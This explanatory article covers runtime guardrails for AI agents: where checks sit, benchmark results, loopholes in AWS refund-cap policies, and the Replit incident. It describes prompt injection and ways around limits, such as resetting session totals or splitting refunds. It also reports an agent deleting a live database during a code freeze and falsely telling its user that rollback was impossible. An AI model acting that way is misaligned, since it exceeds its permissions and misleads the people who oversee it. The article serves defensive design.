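# Types of runtime guardrails for AI agents that act over many steps

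## How a guardrail stands between an agent and its actions

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and shows the model the result, and the model chooses again. Companies use agents to answer customers, pay bills and write software, so a bad choice can move money or delete a file. A runtime guardrail is a check or limit outside the model that decides, while the agent is working, whether a proposed action may take effect. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) uses the term in this narrow sense, which excludes governance documents and after-the-fact audits. A guardrail's policy is the machine-readable rule it applies.

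The idea of a guardrail is much older than language models. Operating systems control which files a program may open, and firewalls control which packets may leave a network. Agents are harder to guard because nobody specifies their actions in advance, and because the text they read while working can change what they do next. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or an email for an agent to read.

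### From model output to effect

One of the tasks that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, set for agents is to pay a bill that sits in a text file. An agent gets through it roughly like this:

1. The program around the model assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, the user's request, a description of each available tool and the history so far.
2. The model generates text. Part of that text is a tool call, a structured request to run a function, with a name and arguments. The first call here asks for the contents of the file.
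3. The program parses the text and extracts the function's name and the arguments.
4. The program sends the call to the tool, either directly or through a gateway, which is a server that every call has to pass.
5. The tool runs on some computer, and reads or changes something there.
6. The result comes back as text, the program adds it to the history, and the loop starts again. The prompt now contains the amount and the account number, and the model proposes a transfer.

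An agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and results in one run. An action changes nothing outside the program until the tool runs, so a guardrail can check it first. The place where a guardrail applies its policy is its enforcement point, which determines what information the check has.

The earliest place a guardrail can act is during generation. The program can rule out words that would complete a forbidden call, as a system named Agent-C does, so that the model never finishes writing it. A check at the gateway comes next and receives the function's name and arguments in clean form before the call has any effect. Koch puts most runtime guardrails at this boundary. A check inside the tool can also consult the tool's own records. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated shop, where the function that exchanges an item first looks up the order and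 returns an error unless its status is "delivered". The lowest level is the operating system. A sandbox is an environment whose operating system or virtual machine limits the files, network and processes a program can reach. It works even on code the agent has just written, but at that level a refund is only a packet sent to a server, and its amount may not be visible.

Some products check an action's result before it reaches the model. This can keep a poisoned file out of the prompt, but it can't stop the action that produced the result. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a small trial of such a scanner on banking tasks. The agent paid the attacker in four of six attacked runs without the scanner and in four of six with it. Six runs prove little about the scanner's quality, but any scanner in this position checks a transfer's result only after the money has been sent.

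### Instructions in the prompt and checks outside the model

A developer can also write the rule "never refund more than the purchase price" into the prompt, where it becomes one of many pieces of text that influence the model's choice. Brooker argues in *Agent Safety is a Box* that this can't be enough. He works on agent policy as an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which sells the kind of gateway he recommends. He writes that people build agents because agents are flexible and find ways around unexpected obstacles, and that the same flexibility makes it hard to guarantee anything by constraining what the model thinks. He grants that careful prompting helps with success rates and cost, but denies that it gives safety. He therefore wants a "box", a deterministic layer outside the agent that limits which tools it can call and what it can do with them. The network lets the agent send packets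 only to the gateway. If the gateway correctly limits each order to one refund of no more than the purchase price, the owner can work out the largest possible loss without knowing anything about the latest prompt injection.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared prompting an agent with blocking its actions, keeping the model and the rules fixed. The agent worked through a project, such as a procurement plan, in which some steps had to wait for others, a step ran only once unless the user ordered it redone, and the user cancelled things midway. Given only the conversation, a large open model (Qwen3-235B, without step-by-step reasoning) passed the strict scoring in 38% of episodes. An accurate checklist in the prompt raised this to 55%, and a direct instruction at each turn raised it to 84%. Adding a gate that refused forbidden steps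 raised it to 98%. In one logged episode, the agent remarked that the checklist marked a step as done, then did the step again.

The gap between direct instructions and the gate depends on the model. When Zhang and colleagues switched reasoning on, the two no longer differed significantly. The gate also has to be right. On a test where the decision to act depended on reading free text correctly, a smaller model did worse with a gate that enforced a mistaken reading than with no help.

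The evidence that instructions fail under attack is limited. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that a warning in the prompt had no detectable effect. The model emitted the attacker's call in 20 of 144 samples without the warning and in 18 of 144 with it. But the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and may have been too weak to use any warning.

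An agent still needs the rules in its prompt to plan sensibly. When Yao and colleagues removed the written airline policy from GPT-4o's prompt, its success rate on airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The guardrail is for when the agent has the rules and breaks them anyway, which happens many times in a long run.

### How small risks add up

If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 100 steps is 1 - 0.99^100, or about 63%. A filter that catches nine in ten breaches cuts the chance per step to 0.1% and the chance over 100 steps to about 10%, but over 1,000 steps the chance is again about 63%. A deterministic check that covers every route to the forbidden action reduces the chance of breaking that rule to zero for any number of steps.

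Breaches at different steps are usually not independent, and they may cluster in certain runs. If one run in ten has a 10% chance of a breach at each step and the other nine never break the rule, the average is still 1% per step, but only about 10% of 100-step runs contain a breach. Real data show similar clustering. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single try. If tries were independent, eight tries would all succeed about 2% of the time, but the measured figure was a little under 25%, because an agent that solves a task once is likely to solve it again. Repeated attacks behave similarly. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* puts an attacker's chance of at least one success in ten tries at 99.6% if the tries are independent, and at 93.6% if the attacker resends the same prompt.

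Dependence can also increase the risk, as when an injected instruction stays in the history and can make every later step riskier. The calculation also assumes that a breach happens at some particular step, which is often false. Koch notes that an agent may look harmless at each step and still produce an unacceptable trajectory. For example, fifty small payments to one account may each be within the rules but unacceptable together.

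### What a check can decide

A guardrail's simplest options are to allow or deny a call. If it denies the call, the tool doesn't run, and the agent usually gets an error message and another turn. A guardrail can also ask a person to approve a call, as in Koch's example of a purchasing agent that needs approval for orders above €5,000. It can substitute another action, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. It can also stop the run, though this doesn't undo the agent's earlier actions. The guard in *PROACT-Agent* (2026) stops the run when it classifies a trajectory as unsafe, and it wrongly stopped 7 of 97 harmless ones.

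A policy also has to specify what happens to a call that no rule mentions. Under default deny, the guardrail refuses it. This stops harmful actions that the policy's author didn't think of, but also legitimate ones. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway that let a banking agent pay only known payees. With no attack under way, the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%, because one of the tasks was a first payment to somebody new.

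A stateless check examines only the current request. Brooker's sample stateless policy lets a refund agent issue a refund if the amount is below 500, so it would not stop a hundred refunds of 499. His rule of one refund per order needs a stateful check, which also examines earlier actions and so must keep a record of them. A session is the group of requests whose history the check can use. If a daily spending total is stored per session, an agent that can open a new session can reset the total to zero.

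### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) concludes that a mechanism that sees only the steps a program has taken so far, and can do nothing except halt the program, can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens". A program breaks such a rule at a definite moment, and nothing afterwards can repair the breach. A monitor can therefore halt the program just before that moment.

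Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. Enforcing this rule takes a small stateful check. The monitor starts in the state "no file read yet", moves to "file read" at the first read, and from then on halts any attempt to send.

A monitor can never detect during a run that a program has broken the rule that a customer who pays will eventually receive the service, because the service might come at the next step. Halting the program would only ensure that the service never comes. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) restates this result for agents that use tools. A gate with a trustworthy clock can enforce a cap on the total transferred to one recipient in a day, but it can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Some theoretical monitors can enforce such a rule by holding the payment back until the confirmation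 arrives, but a gate that must decide on each action before the next one comes can't do this. Once it lets the payment through, the payment is final, but if it blocks the payment, it may be blocking an agent that was about to confirm.

A deadline such as "within 60 seconds" is a safety property, since the breach happens at a definite moment. But Schneider observes that a monitor can't enforce it, because halting a program doesn't halt the clock. A monitor can, however, enforce a limit such as "within 60 steps".

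Designers often replace an "eventually" rule, which requires an action at some point, with a rule that blocks a later action until the required one is done. A guardrail can't make an agent send a confirmation, but it can block the agent from closing the case until the confirmation has gone out. The agent may still do neither. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in their experiment, where the gate stopped forbidden steps but the agent still left out some required ones.

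Schneider's result also requires that the monitor see every relevant step and that the program be unable to tamper with the monitor. An agent that can edit the file that stores its own policy doesn't have a guardrail in this sense.

### Six types of guardrail and four questions

Guardrails for agents differ mostly in what they limit:

- A limit on amounts caps a number in a single call or a running total, such as the money an agent refunds in a day.
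- A time window permits or forbids actions according to the clock or the calendar. In the Replit incident a code freeze of this kind existed only as an instruction to the agent.
- A physical zone keeps a robot or a drone inside a boundary.
- A pre-condition check lets an action run only if a stated fact holds, for instance that the customer has proved who they are.
- Capability removal takes away a tool, permission, credential or network route, so that the agent can't perform the action at all. A system named Progent removes tools task by task.
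- A rule on combinations forbids certain actions together although it allows each of them alone. Schneider's rule about files and messages is one.

The type alone says little about how well a guardrail will work. Four questions are more useful, and they apply to every type.

**Can the check see what it needs?** A gateway that receives an account number can't tell whose account it is unless somebody gives it a list. Some rules turn on meaning, such as a ban on emailing personal information, and there, Ray notes, the gate depends on a judge that makes mistakes. And a check on tool calls has no view of what the agent says. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports on such a check across six kinds of task. The success rate of direct attacks, in which the harmful request comes from the user, fell from 59.9% to 2.5%. Some attacks in customer service and travel aimed only at the wording of the agent's reply, and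 those fell much less, from 41.0% to 30.2%. (Ordinary tasks suffered badly too, with success down from 60.2% to 24.3%.)

An agent may have another permitted way to get a result that a rule is meant to block. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that a rule about sending has to name them all. For example, an agent with email and calendar tools can send text to a stranger in an email or a calendar invitation. A rule that covers only the email tool would not block the invitation.

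A cap on each transfer doesn't limit the total sent over many steps unless something keeps a running count. Ray's daily cap keeps a separate count for each recipient, but it sets no separate limit on the combined amount the agent can send to, for example, twenty recipients.

After a guardrail refuses a call, the agent may give up, ask the user, or try another tool. Researchers often test a guardrail by replaying old logs and marking the calls it would have blocked, but this method can't show what the agent would have done next. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) acknowledges that its own replay results overstate security, because a live agent might have found a way around the block, and understate usefulness, because a live agent might have finished the task by other means. Ray argues more generally that once blocking changes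 what the agent proposes next, data from unguarded runs don't necessarily show how the guarded system will behave.

### AgentDojo and τ-bench

Many of the published results on guardrails come from two test sets released in 2024. One of them, AgentDojo, tests how agents handle attacks. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, and its first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. Debenedetti and colleagues planted an attacker's instruction in the material the agent reads during a task, and they paired user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. For each user task, a short piece of code checks the agent's answer and the state of the simulated world to see whether the agent did what the user asked. Similar code checks whether the attacker got what they wanted. AgentDojo doesn't use a language model for scoring because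 a planted instruction that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

AgentDojo reports three metrics. Task success, which the paper calls utility, is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

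The attacks included in the test set are outdated. In 2024 they worked well against some of the best agents, and in the Slack environment they succeeded against GPT-4o 92% of the time. *aiAuthZ* ran a standard AgentDojo attack on the banking tasks against two models current in 2026, with no guardrail in place, and neither model carried out the attacker's goal in any of 20 cases. If a guardrail is tested in such a setting and no attacks succeed, the guardrail may not have blocked any.

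τ-bench is about following rules with no attacker present. A language model plays a customer of a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks), and the agent has to help while keeping to a written policy. Some of that policy is code inside the tools. The rest exists only as text in the agent's prompt, such as how many free bags each class of traveller gets. At the end the scorer compares the database with the single correct outcome and checks that the agent told the customer certain facts. Both must be right for the task to count. Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure they call pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* tries at the same task, and this is the source of the eight-try figure above.

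Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring can miss broken rules, a gap that matters for guardrails. If the policy tells the agent to get the customer's explicit consent before a return, and the agent skips the question but returns the right item, the final database is correct and the run counts as a success. τ-bench therefore doesn't directly measure conformance, the share of runs in which the agent breaks none of the stated rules.

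Both sets consist of short tasks. According to a comparison in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), the correct solution to a τ-bench task takes 3.0 tool calls on average, in a conversation of some 30 to 50 turns. Yao and colleagues cut every run off at 30 agent actions. The longest user tasks in AgentDojo take up to 18 calls. In 2026 people leave agents to work for hours. If each call carries an independent 1% risk of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is about 3% over three calls and 17% over 18, so tests this short will usually miss a weakness that is almost certain to appear in a run of 500 calls. Three calls are also too few to properly test a limit that is meant to hold over a whole day.

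### When a blocked attack counts as a success

The attack success rate does not always measure harm, because papers count different events under that name. An agent may propose the attacker's action, the tool may run it, and the attacker may get the intended result. *SecureGARD* (2026) reports these events separately for 477 attacked AgentDojo runs. The agent proposed an action in line with the attacker's goal in 38 runs and the action ran in 26, but the attacker's goal was not achieved in any run. The rate is 8.0%, 5.5% or zero, depending on which event is counted.

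AgentDojo mostly checks the final state of the simulated world, but for some goals it searches the record of the agent's calls. That record includes calls that a guardrail denied, so AgentDojo can report a successful attack even though the attacker's call never ran. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), AgentDojo reported 69 successful attacks in 4,745 attacked runs under one of the paper's policies. In 23 of these, the guardrail had denied every one of the attacker's calls. In the other 46, the attacker only wanted certain words in the agent's answer, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover. No forbidden call got past the guardrail in those runs.

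Another test set, Agent Security Bench, counts an attack as successful once the agent calls the harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found a refusal in 5 to 28% of the attacks it scored as successful this way. This is a reasonable way to measure whether an attack gets the model to attempt the harmful action, but the wrong way to test a guardrail, whose job begins after that attempt.

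Benchmarks can also undercount harmful attacks. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes an AgentDojo attack whose goal is to forward all of the victim's unread emails. The attack counts as a failure if the agent misspells the attacker's address or forwards all but one of the emails, even though the second case could still harm the victim.

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) counts only calls that ran with the arguments the attacker wanted, and also records whether the agent finished its legitimate task during the attack. Without the task-completion measure, a guardrail that blocks every call would get a perfect score.

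## Limits on amounts: a refund agent on Amazon's AgentCore

A cap on the size of a refund should be the easiest guardrail to get right, since the check only compares two numbers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a refund cap as an example in its documentation for AgentCore, a set of services for running agents that includes a gateway between an agent and its tools. AWS made the feature that applies policies at this gateway available to all customers on 3 March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

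### One refund through the gateway

Suppose a customer wants $80 back for a broken lamp, and John, a shop employee, asks the support agent to refund it. The model writes a call to the refund tool with 80 as the amount. The program around the model sends this call to the gateway in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It also sends a token that identifies John, issued by the shop's login system.

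The gateway holds the call and has a policy engine check it against policies written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access rules. If the engine allows the call, the gateway forwards it and the tool pays the refund.

A Cedar policy starts with `permit` or `forbid`. It then names a principal (who is asking), an action (here, the refund tool) and a resource (here, one gateway), and it can add a condition. The example `permit` in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* applies if the name in the token is John and `context.input.amount < 500`, where `context.input` holds the arguments of the call.

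AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that the login system issues the token, so the model can't invent the name in it. The model does write the amount. This does no harm when the policy is a cap, because the tool will pay the same amount that the engine checks, but it matters more for other arguments. A sample policy in the same post refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order date, which it takes from the arguments. An agent can get past this rule by writing a later date, unless the tool compares that date with its own records.

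### A refund of exactly $500

AWS's example starts with the requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", but the code checks for `< 500`, so the gateway refuses a refund of exactly $500. The explanation below the code also gives the limit as less than $500, which matches the code but contradicts the requirement. Changing the condition to `<= 500` would fix this. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses `<=` for a limit of $2,500.

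This mistake does little harm. A customer owed $500 has to wait for a human, and the denial looks ordinary in the log. But it would be hard to find by watching the agent work, because refunds of exactly $500 are rare and every other amount is handled correctly. Someone has to test the boundary with refunds of $499, $500 and $501.

Such a short condition can go wrong in two more ways. Cedar compares the bare number, in whatever unit the tool uses, so if the refund tool counts in cents, 500 means $5. The condition also sets no lower limit, so a refund of minus $5,000 satisfies it. The effect of a negative refund depends on the tool, but a second condition requiring the amount to be above zero would block such requests at the gateway.

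### Permits and forbids

AgentCore uses default deny, so a call goes through only if at least one `permit` matches it and no `forbid` does. The order of the policies doesn't matter. An exception in a `forbid` only switches off that `forbid` and doesn't grant permission.

Adding a `forbid` can therefore never allow a request that was previously blocked, but it can block more than the author meant. In one of AWS's examples, a `permit` allows gold customers refunds below $100, while a `forbid` blocks refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Every refund that the `permit` allows is also below $500, so gold customers get no refunds from the agent.

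AWS has a tool that finds such conflicts before the policies take effect. It translates Cedar policies into mathematical formulas and works out which requests they allow. It can also compare two versions of a policy set and report whether the new one allows more. In another AWS example, a developer adds a second condition to the exception in a discount rule. The exception then applies less often, so the rule allows orders it used to refuse, such as one for 73 units of a limited edition, even though the change looks stricter.

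The gateway also applies the policies when an agent requests the list of tools. It leaves out any tool that the current policies would always block, so the model doesn't use a turn on a call that can't succeed.

### Forty refunds of $499

This kind of analysis is possible partly because Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests. The engine always gives the same answer to the same request, so it will approve forty $499 refunds, each under the cap, for a total of $19,960. A prompt injection or an agent stuck in a loop could cause these repeated requests.

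Lowering the cap doesn't help much. At $99 per refund, the agent needs 202 calls to pay out the same sum, and it can easily make that many overnight. The lower cap also prevents John from refunding anything that costs $100.

The shop needs a stateful check, and in August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language for writing such checks. Marc Brooker, who argued for a "box" around the agent, is one of the people behind it, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, but Dogwood adds conditions on what the agent has already done. The engine records a request event for each call, a response event if the tool succeeds, and an error event if the tool fails or a policy denies the call. A condition can check whether a certain event happened in, say, the last hour, how many times it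 happened, or what the amounts in those events add up to.

One of AWS's sample rules blocks transfers once they exceed $50,000 in 12 hours. The same rule for the refund tool, with a cap of $2,000, amounts to this:

```
total = amounts of all refund requests in this session
        in the past 12 hours, including the current one
forbid the refund if total > 2000
```

With refunds of $499, the total after each request is $499, $998, $1,497, $1,996 and $2,495. Four refunds pass and the engine refuses the fifth. The engine counts the current request as part of the history, which is why the rule can stop the refund that would break the cap instead of the one after it. (The sum also inherits the missing lower limit. If the tool accepts negative amounts, a refund of minus $499 makes room for another one.)

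The 12-hour window moves with the clock, so the rule limits how fast the agent can pay out money but not the total. An agent that issues four refunds, waits a little over 12 hours and issues four more can pay out $3,992 a day, or $119,760 over 30 days, without being refused.

Dogwood's windows in AgentCore can't exceed 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. To guarantee a monthly total of $20,000, a shop would therefore have to cap each day at about $640, which is enough for only one $499 refund. InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add windows tied to fixed clock times. These would let a total restart at midnight but wouldn't by themselves create a monthly total.

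### The total belongs to one session

A Dogwood rule uses only the history of the current session. The gateway's caller chooses the session ID and sends it with each request, so a caller can reset the totals to zero by switching to a new ID. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that a limit on the number of calls is therefore "not a security control against a determined caller", and that sums don't carry over between sessions either.

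Ten sessions with four refunds each pay out $19,960, the same as forty refunds with no running total. One employee could open all ten. Ten employees with one session each could also reach that total, because AgentCore combines the session ID with the user's identity, as AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains. So the shop's real limit is $2,000 for each combination of user and session, even if nobody tries to evade it.

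How bad this is depends on who chooses the ID. If the program around the model sets it, for example to the employee's name and today's date, nothing the model writes can change it. But if the agent can run its own code and send requests to the gateway with a valid token, it can pick a new ID at any time.

AWS's documents contradict each other on what happens when the ID is missing. *Temporal policies* says the request fails with an error. The 2026 post on securing agents says AgentCore generates an ID, and that a new ID starts with an empty history. If the post is right, a program that omits the ID starts a new total with every refund, and the cap never applies. A developer can check by sending five $499 refunds without an ID to a test tool.

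Some resets happen without the caller doing anything. When somebody adds or changes a Dogwood policy, AgentCore ends the open sessions, and the sessions that replace them have no history. Even fixing a typo in a policy therefore gives every agent a new $2,000 allowance. According to AWS, a session also ends after 24 hours without activity, but by then every event would already be outside the longest window.

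AWS recommends narrow sessions, such as one conversation or one task, because the engine handles only one authorization request at a time in each session. But a cap on the shop's total refunds needs a broader session. If every customer conversation is a session, the total covers one customer's refunds, which may be useful, but it doesn't show how much the shop has refunded that day.

AWS says that Dogwood in AgentCore cannot enforce a cap across all of a customer's sessions, however the rule is worded. That total has to be kept somewhere all sessions share, and the natural place is the payment system behind the refund tool. A cryptocurrency wallet is in a similar position, since all the money passes through it. MetaMask's *outflow policy* sets a limit on what leaves an account in any 24 hours, including the current transaction. Going over the limit triggers a second authentication step, so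 the owner can still approve the payment. Swaps count toward the total, so if the owner swaps $10 of one currency for a second and then the second for a third, MetaMask counts $20 of outflow, although the owner has spent only fees.

### Simultaneous requests

A rule can add up either the requests or the completed responses. The two versions differ by one word in the code and look similar in a quick test with sequential calls. AWS gives an example, which InfoQ retells, of how much their results can differ. The cap is $5,000, and an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at once, before any has gone through.

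| Transfer | Total of completed transfers | Decision | Total of requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| 2 | $0 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| 3 | $0 | allow | $6,000 | deny |

If the rule adds up only completed transfers, $6,000 leaves the account. The engine decides on the requests one by one, but a decision is much quicker than a transfer, so it makes all three decisions before the first response arrives. This can happen without an attacker, because agents often send several tool calls at once to save time.

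Adding up responses also gives a slightly wrong total when the calls come one at a time, because the current refund has no response yet and isn't counted. With the $2,000 cap, the fifth refund of $499 would pass because the total before it would be $1,996. The sixth would fail, but the shop would already have paid out $2,495.

It is better to base a cap on the refunds requested, but this overstates what the shop has spent. If a $499 refund fails twice because the payment system is down and succeeds on the third attempt, the total is $1,497, although the shop has refunded only $499. Another $499 refund still fits under the cap, but after that the agent can't refund even $5.

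It's less clear whether a refund that the gateway denies also counts toward the total. AWS's post on authoring policies from natural language treats every attempt as a request, including a denied one. But *Authoring temporal policies* lists a request event only for an "authorized request" and lists a denied call as an error. If denied attempts count, the total after the fifth refund is $2,495, and a refund of $4 fails although the shop has spent only $1,996. An agent that retried the $499 refund once an hour would never succeed, because a dozen failed attempts would be added to the total before the first four refunds dropped out of the window.

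*aiAuthZ* describes a gateway that avoids this. It limits how often an agent may call each tool and counts only the calls it allows, so an attacker can't use up the limit with requests that the gateway denies. It also keeps one count for a whole workspace, so a new session doesn't reset it. The gateway doesn't limit amounts of money, but a running total of money could follow the same design.

### When the code doesn't match the rule

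The mistakes in AWS's own samples suggest how hard these rules are to write. The 2026 post on securing agents describes a private bank's assistant that may trade no more than $60,000 in one session. The code for this rule adds up a cost field in the agent's requests for market prices instead of adding up the trades. According to the table under the code, a trade of $30,000 on top of $37,000 should fail, but the rule as printed doesn't count the $37,000.

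Another rule in the same post is meant to stop the agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact with the human adviser. Its code does the reverse, permitting trades *unless* the adviser has been in contact in the past 15 minutes.

These are teaching examples, and AWS presumably tests what it ships more carefully. But a customer who copies them could mistake them for finished policies. The formal analysis that catches mistakes in Cedar doesn't work on Dogwood's conditions about history, and InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. The engine also has to store events, and decisions can take longer as the list grows.

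AWS offers a service that translates written rules into Dogwood and checks that each result is well formed and refers to tools that exist. A policy that computes a sum over the wrong tool can pass both checks, so AWS tells customers to read each generated policy next to the sentence it came from. It also advises them to clarify that sentence before translating it, for example by stating whether attempts or outcomes count, and whether "three transfers per hour" means three by one caller or three from one account.

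A developer can also run a policy in a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them. This would quickly reveal the flaw in the $60,000 rule, since the log would show the policy allowing large trades that it should block. Like a replay of old logs, this mode can't show what the agent does after a refusal.

### Other ways to pay out the same money

An agent that can't refund $900 in one call may try two refunds of $450. The cap on each call and the $2,000 cap on the total both allow this. To stop it, the rule has to link refunds for the same order. Dogwood can do this by counting only earlier requests whose arguments match those of the current one. One of AWS's samples allows at most three refunds per account in an hour.

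In principle, the same method can enforce Brooker's rule of one refund per order. In AgentCore, it only limits refunds to one per order per session in any 24 hours, because the engine deletes older events. A second refund for the same lamp would be allowed two days later. The refund tool can check whether it has ever refunded the lamp, so this rule belongs inside the tool.

A total for one tool also leaves out other tools that cost the shop money. The shop in AWS's examples has a second tool, which applies bulk discounts. If the agent could also issue store credit, a customer who reached the refund cap could ask for credit instead, and a helpful agent might well suggest it. The policy's author has to identify all these tools and limit either each one or their combined total.

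Some calls never reach the gateway. *aiAuthZ* reports an end-to-end test with two agent programs that kept their built-in tools for running commands and reading files. The model used those tools to perform the sensitive action, and the gateway never received a request. The paper's strongest remedy is to keep passwords and keys only on the gateway, so that a tool outside it can't log in to anything.

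Dogwood can also restrict an agent after a refusal. In one AWS sample, when the engine denies a balance lookup, it forbids transfers in that session for three minutes. That gives a confused or hijacked agent less chance to work around the denial. The rule also applies when the lookup fails for a technical reason, because the engine records both denials and technical failures as errors. AWS describes the decisions the engine should return under its sample rules, but not how often a real agent gives up, retries or splits a refund.

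### Lists of allowed values

A policy can list the allowed values for an argument like an account number, where a range makes no sense. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* can restrict payments to known payees, emails to certain recipients and web requests to certain addresses. It runs on a separate machine, where the agent cannot read or change the policy. It also checks a cryptographic signature on each user message and requires every tool call to refer to the latest verified message, so text that merely claims to come from the owner has no effect.

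The paper first tested 15 models on eight attacks, such as a stranger asking the agent to run a command that only the owner may run. The models that completed the test refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the gateway in place, no attack reached a tool. The paper notes that this is unsurprising, since the policy denied exactly the tools that the attacks needed. A comparison on nine reconstructed incidents is more informative. The full gateway would have blocked all nine, while the same rules on arguments without the signatures would have blocked only four. In the other five, the attacker used a tool that the owner legitimately needs, so the check had to identify the requester.

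Signatures can't help against prompt injection, where the agent is working for the real user and reads a poisoned file, so the list has to block the payment. The paper tested this on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 pairs of a user task and an attack in each condition. The attacker's account looked similar enough to a real payee's that a person might confuse them, but it was not on the list, so an exact comparison would reject it.

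The gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. It's hard to say how much harm this prevented, because AgentDojo counted no successful attacks on either model without the gateway. With a different defence, which marks untrusted text in the prompt, two of the 20 attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded, slightly worse than with no defence.

The drawback was easier to see, because success on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80% on both models. Under attack, Gemini 3 Flash completed 60% of the user's tasks without the gateway and 40% with it. If one refused payment to a legitimate new payee moves the ordinary-task result by 20 points, the test had only about five different tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often a real business would run into the problem. A shop that pays the same suppliers every month would rarely notice the list, but an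 agency that hires new freelancers every week would notice it constantly and would probably want a person to review new payees instead of having the gateway refuse them.

A policy can also build its list while the agent works. In one of AWS's samples, the agent may transfer money only to an account that a balance lookup returned in the past hour. This stops the agent from sending money to an account number the model invented. It's weaker against an attacker who has an account at the same bank, because the attacker can inject text telling the agent to look up that account and then pay it.

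### Whether the amount is right

Suppose the lamp cost $48 and the agent refunds $480. The gateway lets the call through because the amount is under $500, the total is under $2,000, and John is allowed to issue refunds. The engine has the arguments, the token, the time and the session's history, but not the price of the lamp.

If the agent has to look up the order first, and the lookup returns the amount the shop owes, a Dogwood rule could allow only a refund of exactly that amount. AWS's rule about looked-up accounts works the same way. But this requires a tool that returns the correct amount, and a shop with such a tool could let it fill in the refund amount so that the model never writes one.

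Even when the refund matches the right price, the customer may not be owed it. The lamp may have arrived intact, or the customer may have broken it. Someone has to judge whether to believe a photograph or a story. AWS says a policy engine can't enforce rules such as one that agents should act in the customer's best financial interest, and leaves them to the agent's instructions, training and evaluation.

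The cap therefore limits the size of a mistake. The wrong refund on the lamp costs the shop $432, but the cap would have stopped a refund of $4,800. A $100 cap would have blocked the $480 refund too, along with every correct refund over $100.

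## Time windows: the code freeze that was only an instruction

Some limits depend on the date or the hour. A common one in software is the code freeze, a period when nobody may change a running system, often because a launch or a holiday is near. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin told an AI agent that a freeze was in force, then reported that the agent had deleted his live database anyway.

### What Lemkin reported

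Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was building an app on Replit, where customers describe what they want in plain language and an agent writes and runs the code. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he was delighted at first and on 17 July called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he posted that the agent had deleted the whole database during a "code freeze and shutdown".

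SaaStr later put the loss at 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies. The app kept test and live data in one database, which Lemkin hadn't realised, and the agent had direct access to it. Fortune reports that the agent, when questioned, admitted running unauthorized commands and ignoring an instruction to wait for human approval. It also said it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. That is poor evidence of the cause, since a language model will produce a plausible explanation for almost anything.

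The same agent wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, was impossible. On 19 July Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. A customer who believed the agent could have given up on recoverable data.

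On 20 July Lemkin tried to freeze the code again. He posted that apps like Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, then reported that the agent had broken this one within seconds.

### What Replit confirmed and changed

In a 20 July post quoted by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database and wrote that this "should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem. About the freeze, he wrote only that the company had heard its users' "pain".

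The details of the freeze come from Lemkin's own account, and The Stack notes that he didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Even his best-known detail is a little uncertain. SaaStr reports that he warned the agent about the freeze eleven times in capital letters, but The Register quotes the same number from a video in which he also complained about a database of 4,000 fictional people.

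Replit began giving each app separate databases for testing and live use, which limits what the agent can reach rather than when it can act. It also improved rollbacks and gave the agent access to Replit's documentation so that it could describe rollbacks correctly. Replit (2025) then launched a plan mode, in which the agent can discuss a project but, Replit promises, won't change any files.

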